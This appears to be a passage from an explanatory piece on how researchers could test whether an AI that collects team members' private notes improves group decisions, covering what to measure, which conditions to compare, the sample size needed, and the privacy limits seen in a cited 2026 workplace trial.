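| The full conversation, including messages to the AI | Which facts surfaced, who mentioned them first, and whether anyone had asked |
| Each person's private judgment afterwards | Whether the facts changed anyone's mind |
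| The decision and the reasons for it | Which facts the group says it used |
| Later results, or ratings by people who don't know whether AI took part | Whether the decision was better |
| Interviews once the results are in | Relevant facts that nobody had thought to write down |

Writing notes may help a team even without AI, so the researchers should randomly assign teams to at least three conditions: their usual meeting, private notes without AI, and private notes with AI. Teams holding their usual meeting would have no notes to compare, but their decisions would show whether writing notes changed what the other teams decided.

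Such a test would need about 160 decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good decisions from 30% to 45%, and more if the same teams contributed several decisions. Few teams make that many comparable decisions in a year, so the study would have to include many teams.

Workplace meetings also don't always fit a planned experiment. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes a trial of AI feedback on meetings at a consulting firm with about 60 employees. The researchers had expected to study teams of three to five, but most meetings had only two people, usually a project's supervisor and someone working under them. They also collected no demographic information, because in such a small firm it could have identified participants. Private notes on what each employee knows and prefers would be far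 more sensitive, and employees who expected their manager to read them might leave out the facts the researchers were looking for.
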